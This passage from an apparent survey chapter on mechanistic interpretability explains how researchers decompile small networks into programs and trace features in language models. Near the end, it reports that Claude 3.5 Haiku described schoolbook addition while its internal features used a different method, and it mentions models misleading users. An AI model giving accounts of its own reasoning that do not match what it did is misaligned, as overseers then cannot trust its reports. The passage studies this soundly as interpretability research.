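2. The heads and neurons combine these values using the identities cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*). This adds the two angles.
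3. For each possible answer *c*, the last weights compute cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*), which equals cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)).
4. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the results to get the final score, or *logit*, for each *c*.

The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. A single frequency would leave little room for error, because with *k* = 1 the number next to the right answer scores 0.998. The network uses five frequencies (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If their cosines are added with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2.

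To check this account, Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the network with their formulas. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency. Substituting the formulas for those neurons left the accuracy unchanged and raised the loss, a measure of error, by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores made the network perform much worse, whereas removing everything else cut the loss by 70%. The formulas therefore leave out small contributions that the network makes to the scores but that do not help it add.

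The researchers also used their account to watch the algorithm form during training, which the network's answers did not show. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and found that the algorithm developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. The network suddenly improved on new pairs afterwards, while training was removing the memorized answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated this kind of measurement most completely. But Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to analyze one tiny network that did one task.

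### A similar network with a different method

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small transformers do not all add in the same way. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and learned the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. The other had constant attention, so its heads always mixed information from the two numbers in the same proportions. It also placed the numbers on circles, but it used a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

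The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the points for *a* and *b* instead of adding their angles. The coordinates of the midpoint are

½(cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*)) = cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2)

½(sin(*wa*) + sin(*wb*)) = cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2)

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, so the line identifies the answer. The midpoint's distance from the center depends on the difference between *a* and *b*. The score for an answer *c* is |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the two points approach opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both midpoints are at the center, so the algorithm cannot distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10.

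The network reduces this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% for three circles. The errors with one circle occurred at particular differences between *a* and *b*, as the formula predicts. For each isolated circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

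The difference probably arises because the Clock has to multiply values that depend on *a* by values that depend on *b*, which ordinary attention can do but constant attention cannot. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which neurons compute easily. When the researchers varied the design between these two extremes, the networks switched sharply from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others did not use circles at all. A researcher who found only that a network used circles could easily have misidentified its algorithm.

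McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each neuron in an addition network responds to a group of answers close together on a circle of one frequency, and several frequencies together single out the right answer. The groups are only approximate, since a prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and the researchers confirmed this in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention.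 *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) similarly recommends looking for the structure that separately trained transformers share, because its implementation varies.

So whether two networks run the same program depends on how detailed the program is. The abstract version may be enough to explain why both networks can add, but only the detailed version predicts that a Pizza network will have trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

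### From a recurrent network to Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) automated the whole process for small recurrent networks. Its system, MIPS, searches for the smallest network that learns a task perfectly, simplifies its weights, and groups its hidden states into clusters, much as the earlier work on automata did. It then goes further by interpreting the clusters. If they form a regular grid, MIPS labels them with whole numbers, and if there are two, four or eight, it can label them with one, two or three bits. Finally, it searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table of transitions and writes them in Python.

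When a network had learned to add binary numbers, its hidden states fell into four clusters. MIPS interpreted these as two bits, *a* and *b*, and produced these rules for updating them:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

Here *c* and *d* are the next digits of the two numbers, and `^` gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The bit *a* is the digit to write down, and *b* is the carry. This is the binary version of the addition method children learn on paper. With some manual work, the researchers used Dafny, a program verifier, to prove that the code adds any two binary numbers correctly, which testing the network could not have shown.

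The researchers tried MIPS on 62 tasks that a recurrent network could learn perfectly. They counted a task as solved only if the Python program made no errors.

| Solved by | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| MIPS and GPT-4 Turbo | 19 |
| MIPS only | 13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo only | 11 |
| Neither | 19 |

GPT-4 Turbo, a language model current in January 2024, was given only example inputs and outputs and had three attempts at each task. The comparison shows that a network's internal states can reveal programs that a language model of that time could not infer from examples. Later models would probably infer more of them.

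MIPS failed when the hidden states were too noisy to give a correct table, or when a network stored information as a continuous quantity, as in the tasks that required finding the most common number in a list. Even a correct program could be hard to read. The program for summing the last five numbers had update rules such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480` when the network's weights had not been simplified. After simplification, the program stored the last five numbers and added them up.

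### A programming language for transformers

Transformers process all their positions in parallel, so Python is an awkward language for describing them. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav proposed RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing language, whose operations mirror a transformer's components. A RASP program starts with two sequences, the tokens and their positions. A `select` operation chooses which positions each position reads from, and an `aggregate` operation combines the values at those positions, so the pair acts as an attention head. Other operations work on one position at a time, as neurons do.

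People can write RASP programs for tasks such as sorting, but a trained transformer may not sort in the same way. Weiss and colleagues compared attention in their programs with attention in transformers trained on the same tasks. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the similarity varied, and the attention matched only partly for string reversal.

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns a RASP program into the weights of a working transformer. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes RASP and Tracr together as a map from human-written programs to transformers. Tracr gave researchers networks whose algorithms they already knew, so they could test methods for recovering a program from a network's weights. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), for instance,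 used transformers compiled from randomly generated RASP programs. But a compiled network is an easier target than a trained one because it certainly contains a short program. Other researchers trained special transformers designed to be converted into programs. Until 2026, nobody had a general method for recovering such programs from transformers trained in the ordinary way.

### Translating an ordinary transformer exactly

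Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, developed a method for extracting a RASP program from a trained transformer. They wanted to test the conjecture that a transformer will show *length generalization*, the ability to handle inputs longer than any in training, if a short RASP program exists for the task. If transformers generalize because they have learned such a program, it should be possible to extract it.

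Their method first translates the transformer into a program that gives exactly the same outputs. Their version of RASP has four main operations:

| Operation | Part of the transformer | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `select` | An attention head's scores | Scores how strongly each position should read each earlier one |
| `aggregate` | An attention head's output | Averages the values at those positions, weighted by the scores |
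| `element_wise_op` | A layer of neurons | Applies a function at each position separately |
| `project` | The final weights | Converts a value into scores for the possible outputs |

The translation relies on the residual stream being a sum. At the start, the stream at each position is a token part plus a position part. The program keeps these as two separate variables, `token` and `pos`, whose entries have obvious meanings. An attention score is a product of two terms, one from the reading position and one from the position being read. Each term is a sum of two parts, so the product splits into four: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each of the four becomes a `select` line with its own matrix, calculated from the weights. Every later component adds more variables in the same way.

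*Layer normalization*, a common part of transformers, does not fit this scheme. It rescales the stream before a component reads it, dividing by a measure of how much the stream's numbers vary. The divisor depends on all the contributions, so they can't be handled separately. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a fixed number can replace the divisor with little effect on the network's outputs. They prove that the translation is exact if this *linear layer norm assumption* holds exactly, and they check for each network whether it holds closely enough.

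An exact translation of a trained network into a program is usually far too long to read, so it is no more useful to a reader than a complete log of the activations. Huang and colleagues trained two transformers to find the most frequent character in a string. The one with one layer of four heads became a program of 56 lines, and the one with four such layers became a program of 16,201,616 lines. The program grows so quickly because each layer of four heads multiplies the number of variables by ten, and each head needs a `select` line for every pair of variables.

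### Shortening the program

The second step removes what the network does not need. Huang and colleagues attach a switch to each connection between parts of the network. Turning a switch off replaces the information passing along that connection with a constant. A training procedure then adjusts the switches and constants to turn off as many connections as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original network's. It starts with whole components and then divides what remains more finely, which avoids having to write out millions of lines.

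The remaining program still contains matrices and functions made up of learned numbers. The method tries to replace each matrix or function with a simple *primitive* from a library. One primitive makes each position read positions that hold a matching token, and another makes each position read the one just before it. If no primitive fits, the method looks for a matrix of mostly zeros and whole numbers, or leaves a person to inspect a chart of what the operation does.

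Both networks that find the most frequent character came down to the same three lines:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(a1)
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty brackets mean there is no `select`, so each position reads itself and all earlier positions equally. The variable `a1` holds the proportion of each character so far. For "babcb", leaving aside the markers around the string, it holds 3/5 for "b" and 1/5 each for "a" and "c". The second line uses these proportions as scores, and the third turns the scores into probabilities, with "b" getting the highest. MIPS failed on this kind of task, where the network stores a proportion instead of moving between discrete states.

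The program for copying a list in which no number occurs twice has two stages. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9. First, every position reads the one before it and stores that token in `a1`:

| Token | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `a1` (previous token) | start marker | 14 | 23 | 6 |

The network then writes the copy one number at a time. If it has just written 23, it finds a position where `a1` is 23 and writes the number there, which is 6. Separate settings for the markers make it begin with the first number and stop after the last. Research on language models had already identified this mechanism, called an *induction head*, and theorists had proposed it for this copying task. The program also shows why no number may repeat. If 23 occurred twice, two positions would match, and the program has no rule for choosing which one to copy from.

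The program must determine which symbols may come next in a string of brackets nested up to four levels deep. It computes the proportions of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. There is always exactly one start marker, so its proportion represents one symbol, and the program can use it to compare counts. The program allows another opening bracket while the proportion of opening brackets minus that of closing brackets is less than four times the proportion of start markers.

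### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Training inputs had at most 50 tokens, and test inputs had up to 150. For each task, they trained networks with many settings and kept the one that did best on long inputs. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program matched the network's predictions at every position that mattered in training, on at least 90% of inputs of up to 150 tokens.

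| | Generalized to longer inputs | Decompiled | Did not generalize | Decompiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks on which no network generalized were binary addition, copying strings with repeated symbols, and deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s.

Networks that failed on long inputs may have been unfairly hard to decompile, because the program had to match their erratic behavior there. The researchers checked this with six networks that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens but failed on the longest inputs. When the program only had to match the network up to 50 tokens, the method could decompile three of the six. It still failed on the other three, even though those networks gave the right answers at those lengths. At least some networks therefore seem to reach correct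 answers in a way that does not reduce to a short program of this kind.

However, a failed decompilation is weaker evidence than a successful one. The method worked for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve levels deep, but not for three. Since the algorithms for the other depths are similar, the failure probably has more to do with that network, for which the layer norm assumption did not hold, than with the language. The link between generalizing and decompiling is also not strict. The researchers trained ten more networks, with different random starting weights, for each of the eight algorithmic tasks that had worked. At least three of these networks decompiled although they scored below 90% on the longest inputs, and three that copied long strings correctly did not decompile.

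The 90% criterion compares only outputs, so a TREPAN tree could pass it too. Huang and colleagues provide stronger evidence by deriving the program from the network's own weights and then showing that the parts they removed made little difference. But the procedure also fits constants, and sometimes whole functions, to keep the outputs close, so some of the agreement could come from the fitting. Swapping a variable such as `a1` between two inputs, in both the program and the network, would be a further test. Some of the programs are also less readable than the three examples above. Only 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of the neuron operations in the published programs became primitives, and a person has to interpret the rest from charts.

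### How a program differs from a circuit

Most work in mechanistic interpretability looks for circuits, but finding a circuit does not necessarily explain what each part does. Researchers also usually find circuits using inputs of one length and form, such as sentences built from a single template. In the copying task, the number to copy next could be anywhere in the list, so a standard circuit would connect the output to every position, and a list of a different length would need a different circuit. The program covers all these cases with one instruction, which reads the position whose previous token matches the current one.

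A program also doesn't show where in the network each step happens. When Huang and colleagues trained ten networks to find the most frequent character, pruning left seven different arrangements of parts and connections, but all ten networks yielded the same program. This helps someone who wants to know what the networks have in common, but someone repairing one still has to know which head or neuron to change.

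### Language models

Nobody has decompiled a whole language model in this way. Huang and colleagues think a simple RASP program probably couldn't express one, because a language model's training data include grammar, facts about the world and many different tasks. 1a3orn and Byrnes made much the same argument about symbolic systems.

The method also works only on transformers that represent positions as GPT-2 did in 2019, and most newer models use other schemes. The exact translation grows very fast with the size of the network. It takes 16 million lines for four layers of four heads, and by the same formula it would take about 6 × 10³² lines for the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Pruning in stages avoids writing out all these lines, but it works only if the network needs just a few of its connections. Layer normalization may be less of a problem, since other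 researchers have fine-tuned language models to work without it with little loss in performance.

A language model could still contain short programs for particular tasks. For example, researchers have found induction heads, which work like the copying program, in real language models. Huang and colleagues leave the question of whether there are many others to future work.

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) describe single attention heads instead of whole models. They gave a language model a summary of where a head's attention goes and asked it to write Python programs that reproduce the pattern from the text alone. They then kept the programs that did best on new sentences. Fewer than 1,000 programs covered the heads of GPT-2 and two larger models with about one and three billion weights. In the best case, the median overlap between the programs'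 patterns and the real ones was 70%. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16% in the best case, and the models still did well on question-answering tests.

These programs imitate attention heads from outside, as TREPAN imitated whole networks. A program can reproduce a head's attention pattern without explaining why the head attends there or what information it passes on. But once a program replaces a head, it is part of the model's computation. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) makes the same distinction between a surrogate, which describes a circuit from outside, and an installed program, which performs the attention when the model runs. A solver can check both, proving that a program is correct or finding a counterexample. A counterexample rules out only the kinds of program that the researchers allowed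 in their search.

Weights can also be written directly instead of learned through training. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent do this with small transformers for 13 algorithmic tasks, including sorting and multiplication. The networks made no errors on 2,000 new examples per task, and half of the tasks needed no more than about 166 weights. To test whether the networks were understandable, the researchers had a language model describe each one in at most 200 words. A fresh session of the agent then rebuilt the network from only the description and the task. The rebuilt networks also made no errors, and had on average 1.74 times as many weights as the originals. Networks built without a description had about 2,000 times as many, so the descriptions conveyed much more than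 the task.

The same agent did worse with language. Its best network for judging whether a film review is positive detects 1,515 hand-written word patterns and reverses the positive ones that follow a negation. Its networks for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing did worse than always giving the more common answer. The agent had complete control over the weights, so the messiness of training did not cause the difficulty. It could translate known algorithms for sorting and multiplication into weights, but nobody has a short algorithm for recognizing a paraphrase.

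## How far can the reasoning of a large language model be traced?

Nobody has recovered a program for a whole language model, but researchers can trace some of the steps a model takes to answer a particular prompt. A readable trace needs parts a person can name. MYCIN's trace consisted of rules because people had written the program as rules. A language model consists of neurons and attention heads, and researchers disagree about whether neurons are the right parts to name.

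### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to inputs with nothing obvious in common. A well-known example in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A list of active neurons is therefore a less readable record of a model's reasoning than it would be if each neuron stood for one concept.

The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks that had to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then restore the list.

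The simplest case uses one number for two features. Suppose a network stores feature A as 1 and feature B as −1, and adds the two if both are present. To read A, it replaces the stored number with zero if the number is negative. To read B, it reverses the sign first and then does the same.

| Features present | Stored number | Reading for A | Reading for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
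| A only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is wrong. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both occur in one input out of 10,000, so the network almost doubles its capacity with few errors. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the method of reading matters too. A plain weighted sum could not separate A from B here, because any weight that gives 1 for A gives −1 for B.

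The toy networks used superposition only when features were rare. When features were common, the networks gave the most important ones their own dimensions and dropped the rest. Anthropic's researchers suggested that real networks might be "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". If so, a single neuron's activation mixes several features, and researchers should look for directions spread over many neurons.

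### Learning features from activations

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to find those directions. It takes in a model's activations at one position, describes them as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and rebuilds the activations from that description. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard version:

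**z** = ReLU(W_enc(**x** − **b**_pre) + **b**_enc)

**x̂** = W_dec **z** + **b**_pre

Loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁

**x** is the list of activations, **x̂** is its reconstruction, and **z** holds the activation of each feature in the dictionary. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the two vectors **b** are learned offsets. The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is based on the sum of the feature activations, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the weight of this second term relative to the first.

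The SAE could make every activation small and every direction long, which would lower the penalty without using fewer features. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) prevents this by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its feature's direction. Gao and colleagues instead dropped the penalty and kept only the *k* largest activations.

The loss rewards accurate and sparse descriptions, which may not be compositional. In the earlier example from Smolensky's work, "dog" was (1, 2) and "man" was (3, 1). An SAE with those two features could rebuild their sum, (4, 3), and the lengths of the two directions would give a penalty of (2.24 + 3.16)λ = 5.40λ. A single feature for "dog and man together" would give a penalty of 5λ. A dictionary with spare capacity can therefore learn separate features for common combinations instead of reusable parts.

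After training, someone has to work out what each feature stands for, usually by reading the passages where it is most active. This can produce explanations that are too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but an earlier scoring method gave a high score to an explanation that covered every use of "stop".

### What the reconstruction loses

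To measure how much an SAE misses, researchers replace the model's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and let the model continue. When Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features, its predictions became about as bad as those of a model trained with 10% of its computing power. The same SAE still scored 98.2% on the usual scale, on which a model with all its activations at that layer set to zero scores zero. Such a model predicts so badly that even a rough reconstruction scores well by comparison.

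Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar problem with the other common score, the share of variance that the SAE reproduces. In many models, a few enormous activations make almost all the variance lie along one direction. An SAE can score well by reproducing that direction almost perfectly, even if it reproduces everything else badly. For Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs reproduced 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models they tested, the share missed outside that direction ranged from 12% to 33%.

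The dominant direction also made the features unstable. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs several times on the same activations with different random starting weights, then ranked the features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no close match in another run. Training the SAE without the dominant direction and adding it back afterwards removed most of the instability among the top-ranked features, but only 44 to 68% of features in the whole dictionary had a match.

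These SAEs were small, and larger ones reconstruct activations better. But the unmatched features raise the same problem as the thousands of explanations for one XOR network. If two dictionaries describe the same activations about equally well but share only half their features, the model does not determine which one to choose.

### The return to neurons

In 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) tested how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, needs to make verbs agree with their subjects. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should give "does" a higher probability than "do". The researchers estimated each neuron's effect on this preference, kept the neurons with the largest effects, and set all the others to their average activations.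 Keeping about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference, and setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it.

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did no better than neurons. Earlier comparisons favored SAE features partly because researchers measured a layer's output after adding up the contributions of its neurons. Measuring each neuron separately gave circuits about 100 times smaller. Unlike SAE features, neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

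Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to find some of the early evidence for superposition in image models and now thinks it was misread. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's essay from October 2026, reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. In newer language models, a neuron's activation can be negative as well as positive, and Cammarata counts each sign separately as a *pole*. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were still unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

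These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before the researchers ignore it. Cammarata attributes many apparently unrelated jobs to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think it combined unrelated things.

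Cammarata's colleagues tested neurons more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only some groups of its neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each one. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

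That test is fairly easy with random text, because a neuron for Colorado is unlikely to be active in a random passage. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement could have undone. The descriptions therefore captured much of what the model used, but only for strong activations.

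Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B added "John" both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activated this neuron didn't mention the name.

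Shone and Dunlap read what a neuron adds using the *J-lens*, which estimates which words a direction in the stream makes a model more likely to produce. The technique comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026). Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but that most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

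Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that superposition might occur in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the stream has much more need for compression. In Llama 3.1 8B, 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each all add to a stream of 4,096 numbers. The neurons' directions have to overlap there, but the activation of any one neuron need not mix unrelated concepts.

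### What a list of neurons does not explain

The pruning result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit, a 2.9% rise in loss, to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but more neurons per token.

| Model family | Sizes tested (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
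| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Tigges and colleagues also left one group of neurons untouched, a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included these neurons in the count, the share of active neurons that the same model kept rose from about 8% to about 18%.

A person could understand all 286,000 neuron labels and still not know why the model chose a word. People had similar trouble with XCON's 6,200 rules and with the unstated plan behind MYCIN's rules. Labeling neurons therefore does not by itself explain complex behavior such as misleading a user, which may involve thousands of neurons with ordinary individual functions. testingthewaters adds that the leading companies do not publish their models' designs, so nobody outside those companies knows whether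 the neuron results apply to their models.

Tigges and colleagues partly answer this objection by tracing which earlier neurons activate a neuron and which later ones use its output. Explaining an answer requires knowing these connections as well as the labels.

### Building an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* shows how features influenced one another while a model processed a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explained how to build one. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

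An SAE describes activations at one point but not the computation that produced them. The researchers therefore used *transcoders*, which read what goes into a layer of neurons and predict what comes out, using a few active features. Theirs were *cross-layer* transcoders, in which a feature reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The training loss is the squared error in the outputs, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

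λ Σ tanh(*c* · ‖**w**ᵢ‖ · *a*ᵢ)

The sum covers all features, where *a*ᵢ is a feature's activation, **w**ᵢ contains all its output weights, and *c* is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, which makes the penalty closer to a count of active features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token.

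Replacing the neurons with these features gives a *replacement model*. For a smaller, 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest ones.

Since half the replacement model's answers differed from the original's, the researchers repaired it for each prompt. They added *error terms*, which correct the transcoder's output at each layer and position. They also kept the original model's attention patterns and the divisors from layer normalization. The repaired model gives exactly the original's outputs on that prompt, but it would do so however bad the transcoder was, so the match is not evidence that the features explain anything.

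With those values held fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions. If feature *s* has activation *a* and its total weight to feature *t* is *w*, the graph has an arrow of strength *a* × *w* from *s* to *t*. For example, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to "say Austin" would contribute 2. Error terms have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

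Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. The researchers prune the graph to the parts that most influence the answer, which typically removes about 90% of the features and other nodes and reduces how much of the model's behavior the graph explains by about 20%. They then group similar features by hand. In one example, they grouped three features that responded to "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter mattered in that prompt.

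The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because the replacement model may reach the same output in a different way. The researchers tested it by changing features in the original model and measuring the effects. A feature's influence in the graph predicted fairly well how much removing it would affect other features, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But when they made the same change in both models, the effects agreed reasonably well one layer later and much less well after many layers.

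### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorized the answer from similar sentences, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

The graph contains the second route, in which features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which combine with features for "capital" to activate "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues checked this by pushing groups of features in the opposite direction from their original activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital". Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" mostly unchanged.

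The researchers also replaced the intermediate step. A similar prompt about Oakland activates features for "California", and the model answers "Sacramento". When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model also answered "Sacramento". The later part of the computation had therefore used "California" in the same way as "Texas", as it should if the representation of the state is a reusable part.

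This test resembles an interchange intervention but is less strict, because the researchers chose how strongly to change the features instead of copying the exact activations from another run. Some swaps with places that are not US states needed larger changes to the features. The method also holds earlier activations at their changed values, so some agreement between the graph and the model is automatic. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues consider the change in the final answer the best evidence.

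The graph also had direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to have used a shortcut alongside the two steps. Arora and colleagues found a similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B by analyzing the model's own neurons instead of transcoders. Small sets of neurons handled steps such as getting from a city to its state, and changing those neurons altered the model's answer. The two-step route is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of transcoders or a peculiarity of one model.

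### Adding 36 and 59

A person who adds 36 and 59 on paper adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, and then adds 3, 5 and 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead used several paths in parallel:

- A precise path worked on the last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activated a feature for adding those two endings, which activated one for sums ending in 5.
- Less precise paths worked on the approximate sizes of the numbers. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated one for sums near 92.

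The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together give the answer.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorized addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show why the model needs such entries. A feature's input here is the sum of two amounts, one depending on the first number and one on the second. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If both inputs in the first pair are high enough to activate the feature, at least one in the second pair must be too. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step without also responding to some other sums, so the model needs an intermediate step.

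Interventions mostly supported the graph. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the approximate size mostly intact, and the model output 98, the result expected if it had added 9 and 9 as the last digits. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

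When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. When a physician typed WHY, MYCIN displayed a translation of the rule it was using, whereas a language model responds to the same question by generating more text.

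The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as citations and tables of costs or astronomical measurements. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that a part of the model keeps its role in new combinations, as `SAME` did in MYCIN.

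The work on addition also showed how easily people mislabel features. After reading example passages, the researchers thought one feature detected sums ending in 5. They then charted when each feature was active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and saw that this one was for adding 6 and 9. Nobody can make such a complete chart for a feature that seems to stand for refusing a request.

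### A case closer to MYCIN

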